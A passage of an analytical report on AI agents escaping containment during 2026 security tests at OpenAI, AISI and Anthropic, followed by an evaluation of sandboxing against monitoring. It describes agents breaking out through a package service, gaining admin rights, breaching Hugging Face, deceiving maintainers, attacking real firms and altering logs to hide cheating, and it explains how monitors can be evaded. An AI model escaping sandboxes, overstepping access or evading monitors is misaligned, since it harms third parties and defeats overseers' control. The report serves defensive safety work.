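The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find a security flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The two models involved in the break-in were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do, so it ran both without the filters that block dangerous security work in its products. This left containment to prevent harm largely by itself.

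OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for the test's answers. Some tasks may have had no solution. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

### The barriers around the test

Each agent worked in its own container, with a shell and a few other tools. OpenAI had put several barriers between each container and the outside world.

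| Barrier | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Container and virtual machine | Keep the agent's code away from other systems | Two agents gained full rights on the surrounding virtual machine on 9 July |
| Outbound network controls | Stop agents from contacting the internet directly | They refused a direct attempt on 9 July |
| Internal package service | Supply software so that containers need not contact public sites | Agents reached the internet through it and used it to exchange messages |
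| Credential for the package service | Let containers fetch packages | Many runs shared it, and agents used it to gain an administrator's rights |
| Security monitoring | Detect suspicious activity on the network and in accounts | It raised alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |

Risky actions did not require approval. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work rather than research tests like this one, though it says its current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

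### One package service, one credential

The package service was a copy of JFrog's Artifactory software that OpenAI ran on its own machines. The idea was sound, because containers need software packages and one internal service is easier to supervise than thousands of containers contacting public sites.

But the service could reach the internet, so an agent that could control its requests had internet access too. Every container could also reach the service, so it connected runs that were supposed to be separate. The network barrier and the separation between agents both depended on this one program, and its flaws caused both to fail.

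The agents started exchanging messages without exploiting a flaw. On 12 May, an agent in a training run was missing a file and left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, using the credential that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI calls this a "reader" credential in its timeline, but it evidently also allowed writing. A credential limited to downloads would have blocked this first message board.

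The same credential mattered more on 26 June, when agents exploited a flaw in the service to turn it into an administrator's credential, and one of them created a lasting account for itself. Sharing the credential between runs probably also made it harder to trace activity to one run or to cut that run off.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July. By 8 July the agents had a new message board on the rebuilt service. Removing the credential did not end their access, because parts of that service answered requests without one.

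The patching company might well run its own internal package server. That server should have no route to the internet while a sandbox can reach it, and a separate program should load approved packages in advance. Blocking uploads to the server would not be enough to make it safe.

Some of OpenAI's other workloads could also reach the web through a service that fetched pages under central controls. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated task used that service to create files on Hugging Face with account tokens that other people had accidentally made public. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July breach. The same weakness let files leave Anthropic's Cowork through an approved destination.

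These leaks may also have changed the models. The research model trained during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, and that some had been rewarded. A weak sandbox during training can therefore make an agent more likely to test the sandbox it works in later.

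### What people did about the warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date | Warning | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident in a form that showed its importance | Agents kept using the service |
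| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a search for open network services | Responders traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Agents were running their own code inside the package service by 29 June |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed late on 4 July, and an alert followed on 5 July | OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled credentials and rebuilt it | Security tests resumed on 7 July |
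| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of the package service's accounts | Responders began stopping the tests later that day | By then the Hugging Face breach was over |

Communication failed after somebody noticed in late May that agents were online when they should not have been. That observation was enough to disprove the assumption that the test environment was sealed, but OpenAI says that nobody yet understood what the message board and the internet access meant for containment.

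On 27 June, detection and most of the investigation worked. The responders correctly connected the port sweep to a security test in which agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff then advised against stopping the run. Perhaps a port sweep looked normal for a test that asks agents to find and exploit flaws, so the agents did not need to disguise it.

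A week later, late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the run's agents brought down OpenAI's package service. On 5 July, investigators found an unauthorised account, unauthorised code and changed settings. They took the service offline that day, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog on 6 July.

Even so, they responded to an agent problem by repairing a server. The leaders handling the incident did not know how significant the message board was, although responders had identified it on 27 June. Security tests resumed on 7 July with the research model still included.

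The repair blocked the known flaw and gave OpenAI about 47 hours of containment, though the tests were not running for part of that time. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed later that day. An agent reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July.

### The breach of 11 to 13 July

On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped an agent from connecting directly to the internet, but not from going through the package service instead. The agent already had full rights on the virtual machine around its sandbox, but those rights evidently did not give it power over the controls. A test of direct connections alone would have recorded a pass because it would not have covered the package service.

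On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets there, copy four private code repositories and gain administrator-equivalent access to a cluster of servers. They went from access to one worker to control over parts of several clusters in less than 13 hours.

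Least privilege limited the damage where Hugging Face had kept permissions narrow, even after an agent was inside. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained temporary credentials from a worker's machine, but they covered only that machine and what ran on it, and the system refused the agent's requests for anything beyond that. Elsewhere in the company's systems, a worker's account could read a secret that could be used to reach a whole cluster.

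Agents also changed a private code repository and proposed adding their change to the main version. The proposal was closed without being merged, so the change never reached production. OpenAI does not say in its report who or what closed it.

OpenAI's timeline lists no alarm from its own monitoring during the breach. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

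### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert on 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, concerned a further attack, this time on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, and the worst of the attack happened between those times. By 14:43, agents had stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 15:59, they gained full control of the machine running the package service. All three dated alerts fell on a weekend, though OpenAI does not say whether that slowed the response.

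Stopping the earlier runs had not removed the means of attack they left behind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that, in a separate run on the same day, a different internal model found signing-key material that previous agents had left in the package service and used it to make a new administrator's credential.

OpenAI responded far more forcefully once it connected the alert to Hugging Face on 20 July. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 areas of the package service that agents had used for messages. They also blocked ExploitGym from running. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model.

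The records were more reliable than most of the other safeguards. Models in the incident sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders. OpenAI observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but found that none of them changed the logs that graders and monitors read. It could therefore reconstruct months of activity, and files it preserved helped to identify the link with Hugging Face.

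Outsiders checked only part of this account. METR (2026) says that OpenAI set the period for its independent review as 26 June to 13 July, and that nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. Redwood Research, which took part in the review, says the scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process, the earlier training incidents and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. The reviewers took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate.

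The account of who saw which alarm and what they decided comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI had little reason to invent the advice of 27 June, because it makes the company look bad, but it might have left out other warnings or better explanations for the decisions.

### The UK institute's tests, with the internet switched on

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs of a security exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. The agents did not need to escape to reach the internet, because AISI had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' security filters.

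In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but the human maintainer refused it.

The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. Assessing only the sandbox would have made the test look successful, but egress control was missing. AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, but had not reconsidered quickly enough whether open access was still an acceptable risk with more capable models.

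Written limits did not make up for this. According to OpenAI, whose model was among those tested, the task listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. AISI adds that it had not specifically told the agents to keep their internet use within bounds or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task appear unsolvable within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed.

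The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI responded much better than OpenAI had on 27 June, but the alert was up to three days late because nobody had built a monitor for the exercise itself.

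AISI's agents also found a way to share work between runs. One left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents had used an internal service for the same purpose. Both operators had separated the agents' machines but left a place where the agents could all write.

### Test environments connected by mistake

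Anthropic found its four incidents by searching old records. It attributes Claude's internet access in them to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. No one granted the access deliberately, and Claude did not escape to gain it. The only isolation was a false statement in the prompts that Claude was offline.

The prompts also did not limit where Claude could look for the secret information it had to find. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. When Claude had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords.

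Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is a strong case for egress control, provided someone checks that it is in place.

One of the victims had a similar weakness. When Mythos 5 published its harmful software package, a security company's automatic scanner installed it to inspect it. Anthropic believes that the scanner treated packages from the public registry as safe to install. The package's code found credentials there and sent them out, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. A program that opens suspicious packages clearly needs to do so in a sandbox that contains no credentials.

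### September's DNS case

Another egress control failed at OpenAI on 20 September. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in a training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that looks up a site's network address from its name, and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run.

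The restriction failed again, but the warning worked much better than it had in June. OpenAI's systems flagged the activity within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, which shows that OpenAI could get a suspicious case to a reviewer quickly. Those times only run to the start of the review, so they cannot be compared directly with the five and a half hours it took to begin stopping runs on 19 July.

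### The failures side by side

In the table below, "alarm ignored" means somebody received a warning and let the activity continue, even if they investigated first. "Absent" covers safeguards the operator deliberately left out and those nobody considered.

| Safeguard | OpenAI, May–July | AISI, July | Anthropic's test environments | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Misconfigured: shared between runs, and allowed writing | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
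| Sandbox around the code | Defeated | Held, but no agent tried to break out | Held, but Claude did not try to break out | Not reported |
| Egress control | Held against a direct connection; defeated through the package service | Absent: open access granted | Misconfigured: open access by mistake | Defeated: the DNS filter |
| Approval gate | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not reported |
| Monitoring during the run | Held on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July; no alarm listed during the breach | Absent for the exercise; general monitoring caught it late | Absent | Held: flagged within 15 minutes |
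| Response to warnings | Alarm ignored in late May and on 27 June; incomplete on 5 July; slow on 19 July | Held: runs stopped within an hour | No alarm to answer | Held: review began three minutes after the flag |
| Records | Held | Held | Held, but unread for up to seven months | Not reported |
| Checks by outsiders | Defeated in part; Hugging Face detected the breach | Held: a maintainer refused the code | Mixed: the registry removed the package, but two organisations noticed nothing | Not reported |

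Counting the failures in a row of this table would be a misleading measure of a safeguard's reliability, because the table includes only cases where something went wrong. When a sandbox stops an agent, the result is usually a refused request in a log, and companies rarely publish those. OpenAI's timeline mentions a few refusals, such as the three failed connections on 6 July, but only because investigators were tracing how the agents eventually got out.

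Calculating a barrier's failure rate requires knowing how often agents tested it and how often they got through. None of these accounts gives both numbers. Anthropic's figure of six in 141,006 is the share of all runs that had incidents, and most of those runs may never have tested a barrier. AISI's 10 in 122 measures how often agents misbehaved with open internet access, and the runs were not independent because later agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

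The cases are also unusual because most of the agents had been told to attack something, and their operators had switched off safeguards that customers normally get. A patching agent isn't told to attack anything, so it would probably try to get past its barriers less often. But it would have legitimate access to production systems, which the agents in these cases had to break into.

The incidents also do not show how the safeguards would perform against an agent that wanted to stay hidden. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents searched the network noisily enough to set off an alarm and overloaded the service they depended on. An agent working against its operators would have had good reason to avoid both.

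## Can restrictions replace monitoring, or monitoring replace restrictions?

After the July breach, commentators disagreed about which safeguard OpenAI should have relied on. Some blamed weak restrictions, while others doubted that any restriction would hold a capable agent for long. The dispute is mainly over whether restrictions or monitoring should come first, and how far a company can relax one once the other is strong. Hardly anyone argued that either makes the other unnecessary.

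### Where the positions differ

Many security practitioners think the companies neglected ordinary precautions. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* argues that the agents simply pursued the goals their operators gave them, so companies should worry less about how clever a model is and more about what it can reach. The article recommends rules they already apply to people and ordinary software, such as least privilege and dividing a network into separate parts. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says that a test like OpenAI's should run on machines with no internet connection. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, calls OpenAI "maybe a little sloppy".

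Even these critics want some monitoring. Shea-Blymyer suggests having language models read security logs, because the logs contain too much for a person to follow. The Infosecurity article asks how quickly a company can interrupt an agent that starts to misbehave.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, agree with much of the practitioners' case. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and they admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. But they deny that securing agents only requires applying 30-year-old methods to a new kind of program. They argue that because agents keep improving, companies also have to fund research into better methods, turn existing research into usable tools, and make sure their staff use them. Their argument doesn't favour restrictions or monitoring over the other, because they use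 "control" to mean measures outside the model, which include both.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) assesses other people's arguments, and the facts he collects support both sides. OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July without fixing an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks, the kind of neglect the practitioners complain about. But the agents also exploited flaws that nobody had reported, which even diligent patching cannot remove. Pilling's advice would probably have contained the agents in both cases, but it doesn't help the patching company, whose agent has to reach production servers to do its job.

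Anthropic advises developers to contain an agent through its environment before they try to steer the model's behaviour, and says that a tight perimeter "means you can relax oversight". Its example is a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run without anyone approving each action. Anthropic reasons that any safeguard based on a model's judgement sometimes fails, and a persistent attacker can try many times. In one benchmark, planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.

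Anthropic mostly relaxes the approval of individual actions, rather than other oversight. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They have partly replaced approval with monitoring, and Anthropic warns that monitoring also depends on users paying attention.

OpenAI drew a different lesson from July. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, concludes that the company "should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models". OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, but it has not loosened its restrictions in exchange. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access. During training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, OpenAI relies more on both sandboxing and monitoring. As a model gains wider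 access in deployment, OpenAI gives more weight to the model's alignment and to controls built into the product.

The columnist Olson argues in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face shows AI is getting too hard* that a sandbox is "just software", so it can contain bugs, and the models inside are getting better at finding them. An OpenAI employee quoted in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* similarly says that the company tries to patch every escape but cannot anticipate everything a creative model might do. This is a good argument against relying on one boundary, but a weaker one for relying on a monitor instead, because a monitor is also software and has flaws.

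### Four kinds of harm

Whether restrictions or monitoring would be enough alone depends on how the harm would happen. The table gives an example of each kind of harm for the patching agent.

| Kind of harm | Example | What restrictions can do | What monitoring can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the agent's permissions | The agent asks for customer records | Block the request | Report the attempt |
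| Inside its permissions | It installs a patch that contains a security hole | Limit how many servers get the patch at once | Find the hole, if the reviewer can recognise it |
| Through a flaw in the boundary | Code in the test sandbox reaches the company's network | Stop it at a second boundary without the same flaw | Notice the activity and stop the run, if the monitor still works |
| Through many small permitted steps | Each night it returns one server to an old, unsafe version | Cap the total | Spot the pattern, if somebody compares records over weeks |

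Restrictions are clearly better than monitoring at preventing harm that would require permissions the agent doesn't have. If a company gave the agent full access and relied on a monitor, the monitor would have to catch every attempt to send the records out before it succeeded.

Monitoring is needed for harm the agent can do within its permissions, because restrictions don't stop it. The policy checker will allow a bad patch that meets the written conditions, so somebody has to read the patch. The operator can sometimes change the permissions to exclude a harmful action, though. After files left Cowork through an approved destination, Anthropic narrowed the permission so that a proxy could refuse the same upload. The patching company should therefore try to narrow a permission before relying on a monitor to police its use. It can't do this with the permission to install patches, which the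 agent needs.

When a flaw in the boundary defeats one restriction, another safeguard has to stop the agent, and that safeguard could be a second restriction. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls meant to keep agents off the internet even if they take over one supporting service, as they did in July. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the improvements OpenAI made after July did not prevent the September escape. According to Dalmacija Danas' *OpenAI zaustavio rad na najnaprednijim AI modelima*, OpenAI then added two independent protections and claimed that either one alone would have prevented the September escape.

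More layers reduce the risk, but *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that OpenAI's later tests found weaknesses even in hardened boundaries. A company should therefore assume that some flaws remain and have a monitor that can still track the agent after it escapes. That monitor should use information from outside the broken boundary, such as network records.

Harm that builds up through small permitted steps is hard for both restrictions and monitoring to stop. Suppose the patching agent restores yesterday's version on a different server each night and reports a compatibility problem. The sample policy allows this, and a monitor that reads one night's work sees an ordinary repair. After forty nights, forty servers lack a security fix. A restriction can help if it takes earlier actions into account, for example by requiring an engineer's approval after the third restoration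 in a week. A monitor or an auditor can compare the nights and investigate why the same problem keeps coming back.

OpenAI had a related difficulty with a model trained to work for long periods. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, partly because a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access, then added monitoring of the whole sequence of actions before it restored limited use. For the patching agent, monitoring has to cover a sequence of many runs because each night's run is harmless by itself, but the harm builds slowly enough to give an auditor time to find it.

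### OpenAI's replay of the July incident

The best evidence for monitoring concerns a flaw in the boundary. On 29 October, in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company described the monitoring system it had expanded after July. The system spends little computing power on most activity and more on suspicious cases:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They tolerate many false alarms, and OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of what they don't flag.
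2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the rest of the history and reconstructs what happened. It can also run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records.
5. A person receives the alert and decides what to do.

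NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that the most advanced training runs and internal use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, so an agent may do a lot during a long turn before it is checked. OpenAI is moving to check them at least every 30 minutes.

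To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with the new monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, as Business Today reports, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running these monitors on its cybersecurity tests in July, so much of the improvement comes from switching monitors on where they were missing, which any company could do.

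The lead time looks ample. In August, OpenAI set a rule that staff should pause any activity that triggers one of its most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In November, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. If all of this had been in place and worked as described, the July run would have ended about an hour after the escape, with more than 29 hours to spare.

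An hour was short in July only because the agents took more than a day to reach their target. An agent that already has access to production could do its damage much sooner. If the patching agent were copying customer records and were paused after an hour, it would already have copied many customers' records.

OpenAI also ran the replay itself, and nobody outside the company has published a validation of the result. OpenAI knew what the July agents had done before it finished building the new system. Detecting a known case is a reasonable minimum for a monitor, but it is little evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar one. A single replay also can't measure how many false alarms the staff would have had to read that week.

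The July agents were also easy to detect, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe such agents as incompetent at hiding their traces. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi expects monitoring of a model's written reasoning to lose most of its value where it matters, because OpenAI reports that its newer model evades this monitoring better in some tests. He accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they have access to both the reasoning and the actions. According to РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses. This outside scrutiny is useful, though it does not confirm the replay.

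An early alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI had missed several chances since late May. In September, a person began reviewing the alert within minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. The model kept running for about two and a half hours after the flag, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That is five times as long as the August rule allowed for deciding on a serious alert. The September case is better evidence than the replay because it happened live, and it suggests that OpenAI had become much faster at noticing a problem than at stopping it.

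According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says its training work now stops automatically if monitoring detects internet access. This avoids waiting for a person to step in, but the monitor still has to detect the access and the shutdown has to work.

### What each safeguard costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies a good deal between workloads. If the patching company spent $5,000 a month running its agent and had the same overhead, monitoring would cost another $1,000. OpenAI's estimate doesn't cover the engineers who answer the alarms, and they would probably cost more than that.

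Monitoring can also cause delay. Under OpenAI's August rule, a false alarm that staff cannot clear within half an hour stops the work, and stopping a large training run is expensive. A company that wants to respond quickly to alarms has to accept some of these interruptions.

OpenAI gives no comparable percentage for restrictions. It says that meeting its new security standards took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays" to its research. When it wrote this in August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to safer environments. It had also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its environments and expand monitoring, so restrictions account for only part of the delay.

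Restrictions can also make an agent less useful. In the AgentSandbox tests, removing whole tools left the agent unable to finish some ordinary tasks. An agent without internet access can't look up an unfamiliar error message, and its operators must supply whatever it might need in advance. These losses are harder to price than computing power, and they tempt staff to grant exceptions.

A monitor uses more computing power with every action the agent takes. A restriction takes most of its effort at the start, when people design it and change existing workflows to fit it, though somebody still has to maintain it and handle exceptions. The patching agent does much the same thing every night, so a few weeks spent building narrow tools for it should prove worthwhile fairly quickly. A research agent with a new task every day would constantly need new permissions, so its operators might reasonably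 spend more on monitoring.

Some restrictions make an agent more useful overall, because the company would otherwise consider it too risky to run. Anthropic says that a company can give an agent that only reads a database to far more users than one that can change a production system. It judged the potential damage from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too great for release in April 2026. A company weighing a restriction should therefore consider what it would let the agent do without it, which may be nothing.

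### Fewer routes to watch

Restrictions also make monitoring easier by leaving the agent fewer legitimate ways to act. Suppose the patching agent can contact any website. A monitor then has to judge thousands of requests, and a visit to an unfamiliar site might be research into a fault or the start of a leak. If the agent may contact only the update server, the monitor can treat a request to any other address as suspicious without working out its purpose.

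Sandboxing reduces a monitor's false alarms by leaving fewer actions to review. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 Codex actions, the sandbox handled all but 720 without review. If a reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, reviewing all 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms, while reviewing the 720 would produce about seven, few enough for an engineer to investigate properly. If the agent may be hostile, the actions inside the sandbox still need some checking, but it can be slower and less urgent as long as the sandbox contains the agent.

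Refused requests are also useful warnings. Dalmacija Danas reports that before the September escape, the model tried to contact the chatbot directly and the network blocked it. The model then found another way. OpenAI's controls had also refused a direct connection shortly before the July breach. If a restriction only blocks requests, a determined agent can keep trying, so the company should send refusals to the monitor and pause the agent if they continue. An honest agent will sometimes ask for something it can't have, but it has little reason to keep looking for ways around the refusal.

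Some restrictions can make monitoring harder. A virtual machine can hide what happens inside it from the company's security software, so the operator has to decide in advance which records to export. The patching company would gain most from limits that make the agent's work narrower and more visible, such as replacing free-form shell commands with `install_update`. Its monitor could then spend less effort working out what a command does and more on reading the patches.

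## How much credit should an evaluation give each safeguard?

The patching company now has narrow tools, a sandbox and a monitor. Its evaluator has to estimate how much each contributes, because the company will use the estimates to decide where to spend money next and whether to give the agent any access to production. A monitor that misses one theft in five is easy to score, but a permission restriction that blocked every theft during the test is harder because it might still fail later.

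### Three ways to count a restriction

Suppose the red team wants to steal customer records, and the agent's account has no right to read them. The evaluator can assume that this restriction holds and drop theft from the list of attacks. The red team then spends its time on harm the agent could do with the access it has. This saves work, but it assumes a lot. Clymer and colleagues divide an argument from isolation into two claims: the agent can affect the world only through a few intended channels, and it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through them. An evaluator who drops the blocked attacks has assumed the first claim and tests only the second. Before July, an evaluator who made the same assumption about OpenAI's test environment would have dropped every attack that needed the internet.

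The assumption is safest when the thing at risk is outside the agent's environment. If customer records are on a network that the agent's servers cannot reach, protecting them doesn't depend on a permission check that could fail. Even then, somebody should check that no engineer has left a copy of the database on a test server.

The evaluator can instead test the restriction as part of the whole system. The red team attempts the theft with every safeguard switched on, and the evaluator counts how often it gets the records. OpenAI says it similarly reviews whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's abilities and access at each stage of development. Testing the whole system can reveal unexpected interactions between safeguards.

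Such a test can miss rare failures, though. If 1% of attempts succeed, there is about a 37% chance that a hundred attempts will produce no successes. A good restriction also leaves the monitor largely untested. If the permission check stops 95 of 100 attempted thefts, the monitor has only five left to catch, which is too few to show how well it would perform if the permission check failed.

The third option is to assign the restriction a failure probability and test the monitor separately, on attacks that begin after the restriction has failed. The red team gets working access to the database and tries to take the records out unnoticed. OpenAI's replay of the July incident was a test of this kind with a single case. Blocked attacks still count in the calculation, but at a reduced weight. The drawback is that someone has to justify the failure probability, which is harder than assuming it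 is zero.

### The risk on one path

A path is one route to one kind of harm. Given that the agent makes an attempt, the risk on a path is:

risk = P(restriction fails) × P(monitoring misses, given that failure) × severity

Clymer and colleagues split the risk from a group of AI systems into the chance that one makes a competent attempt and the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developers catch one. A control evaluation assumes a hostile model, so it sets the chance of an attempt to 1, and its results are conditional on the agent making an attempt.

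The table applies the formula to the patching agent. All the numbers are invented. Severity is on a scale where the theft of the customer records counts as 10.

| Path | Restriction fails | Monitoring misses | Severity | Loss with monitoring only | Loss with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal customer records | 5% | 20% | 10 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Delete the backups | 1% | 20% | 5 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Install a flawed patch | No restriction covers it | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

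A hostile agent that knows these numbers will choose the path with the highest expected loss. With monitoring alone, it steals the records, for an expected loss of 2.0. Once the restrictions are added, it installs a flawed patch instead, and the expected loss is 0.2. The restrictions therefore cut the expected loss by 90%. An evaluator who averaged the three paths would report a final loss of about 0.1, which is too low because the agent doesn't choose at random.

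Improving the data restriction further would not now reduce the expected loss. If the company cut the restriction's failure rate from 5% to 1%, the agent would still install the flawed patch, and the loss would stay at 0.2. If better review halved the share of flawed patches that the monitor misses, the loss would fall to 0.1. Theft would then be equally attractive to the agent, and the data restriction would be worth improving again.

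An evaluator who assumed the restrictions would hold would also have reported 0.2, since the flawed patch would be the only path left. The two methods agree here because the restrictions are fairly strong and the monitor works as well as usual after they fail. Often, the monitor will work less well once the restrictions have failed.

### When the same agent beats both safeguards

The 20% miss rate is an average over all the attempts in the monitor's test, most of them by agents of ordinary skill. An agent that can get past the data restriction is probably also better than average at hiding. If such an agent evades monitoring 80% of the time, the expected loss from theft is 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4, four times the earlier figure, and theft is again the worst path. An evaluation that assumed the restriction holds would then understate the risk by half.

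The evaluator may not need to know the 80% precisely. Theft outweighs the flawed patch when the monitor misses more than 40% of the thefts that pass the restriction, because 0.05 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.2. A test with a few dozen attempts might show whether the true miss rate is well above or well below 40%.

Skill is only one reason for safeguards to fail together. Clymer and colleagues list several for an agent and the models that watch it:

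- **Correlated mistakes:** models trained on similar data misjudge the same cases.
- **A strategy that fools every monitor:** for example, the agent finds a way to make a theft look like a routine backup.
- **A shared input:** one planted document misleads the agent and the monitor.
- **A hidden trigger:** somebody has trained the models to misbehave when they read a certain phrase.
- **Coordination:** the models wait for a moment when they can all misbehave at once.

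One proposal is to train the monitoring models on different data and then measure whether their mistakes still coincide. Gradual deployment helps with unrelated failures, because developers can see the failure rate rising before several failures happen together. It helps much less with correlated failures, which can cause a catastrophe without warning.

Monitoring can also depend on a restriction when the people or software interpreting an alarm assume that the restriction worked. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that, after the September escape, OpenAI found that some alerts had been misread. If an agent hadn't obtained the information it wanted, the reviewer could conclude that its attempt to reach an outside service had failed, even though requests had left the sandbox. The assumption that the sandbox had held made the escape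 harder to notice.

### Many attempts

The patching agent works every night, so it may get more than one chance. If an attempt that fails has no consequences, the agent can simply try again. Clymer and colleagues give a formula for the chance that it succeeds before anyone catches it, treating each attempt as independent:

P(succeeds) / [P(succeeds) + P(caught)]

On the theft path, 1% of attempts succeed (5% × 20%). P(caught) depends on what happens to refused requests. If the company sends them to the monitor, and the monitor recognises 80% of all attempts, including the blocked ones, the agent succeeds before being caught about 1.2% of the time (0.01/0.81), for an expected loss of 0.12.

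Now suppose the database refuses requests silently and the monitor checks only requests that go through. The monitor catches 4% of attempts (5% × 80%), and the agent's chance of eventually succeeding is 0.01/0.05, or 20%. The expected loss is back to 2.0, the same as with no restriction, because the permission check only delays the theft.

That result depends on what the 5% means. If the restriction has a separate 5% chance of failing on each attempt, perhaps because an engineer sometimes leaves access open, an agent that keeps trying is more likely to get through. If 5% is the evaluator's estimate of the chance that the database software has an exploitable flaw at all, an agent facing sound software can try for years without success, and the loss stays at 0.1 even with silent refusals. Evaluators who give a failure probability should therefore state whether it applies to each attempt or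 to the restriction as a whole.

Clymer and colleagues point out that real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that fails unnoticed may learn how the safeguards work. They suggest allowing the model a generous number of failed practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

### Credit depends on the order

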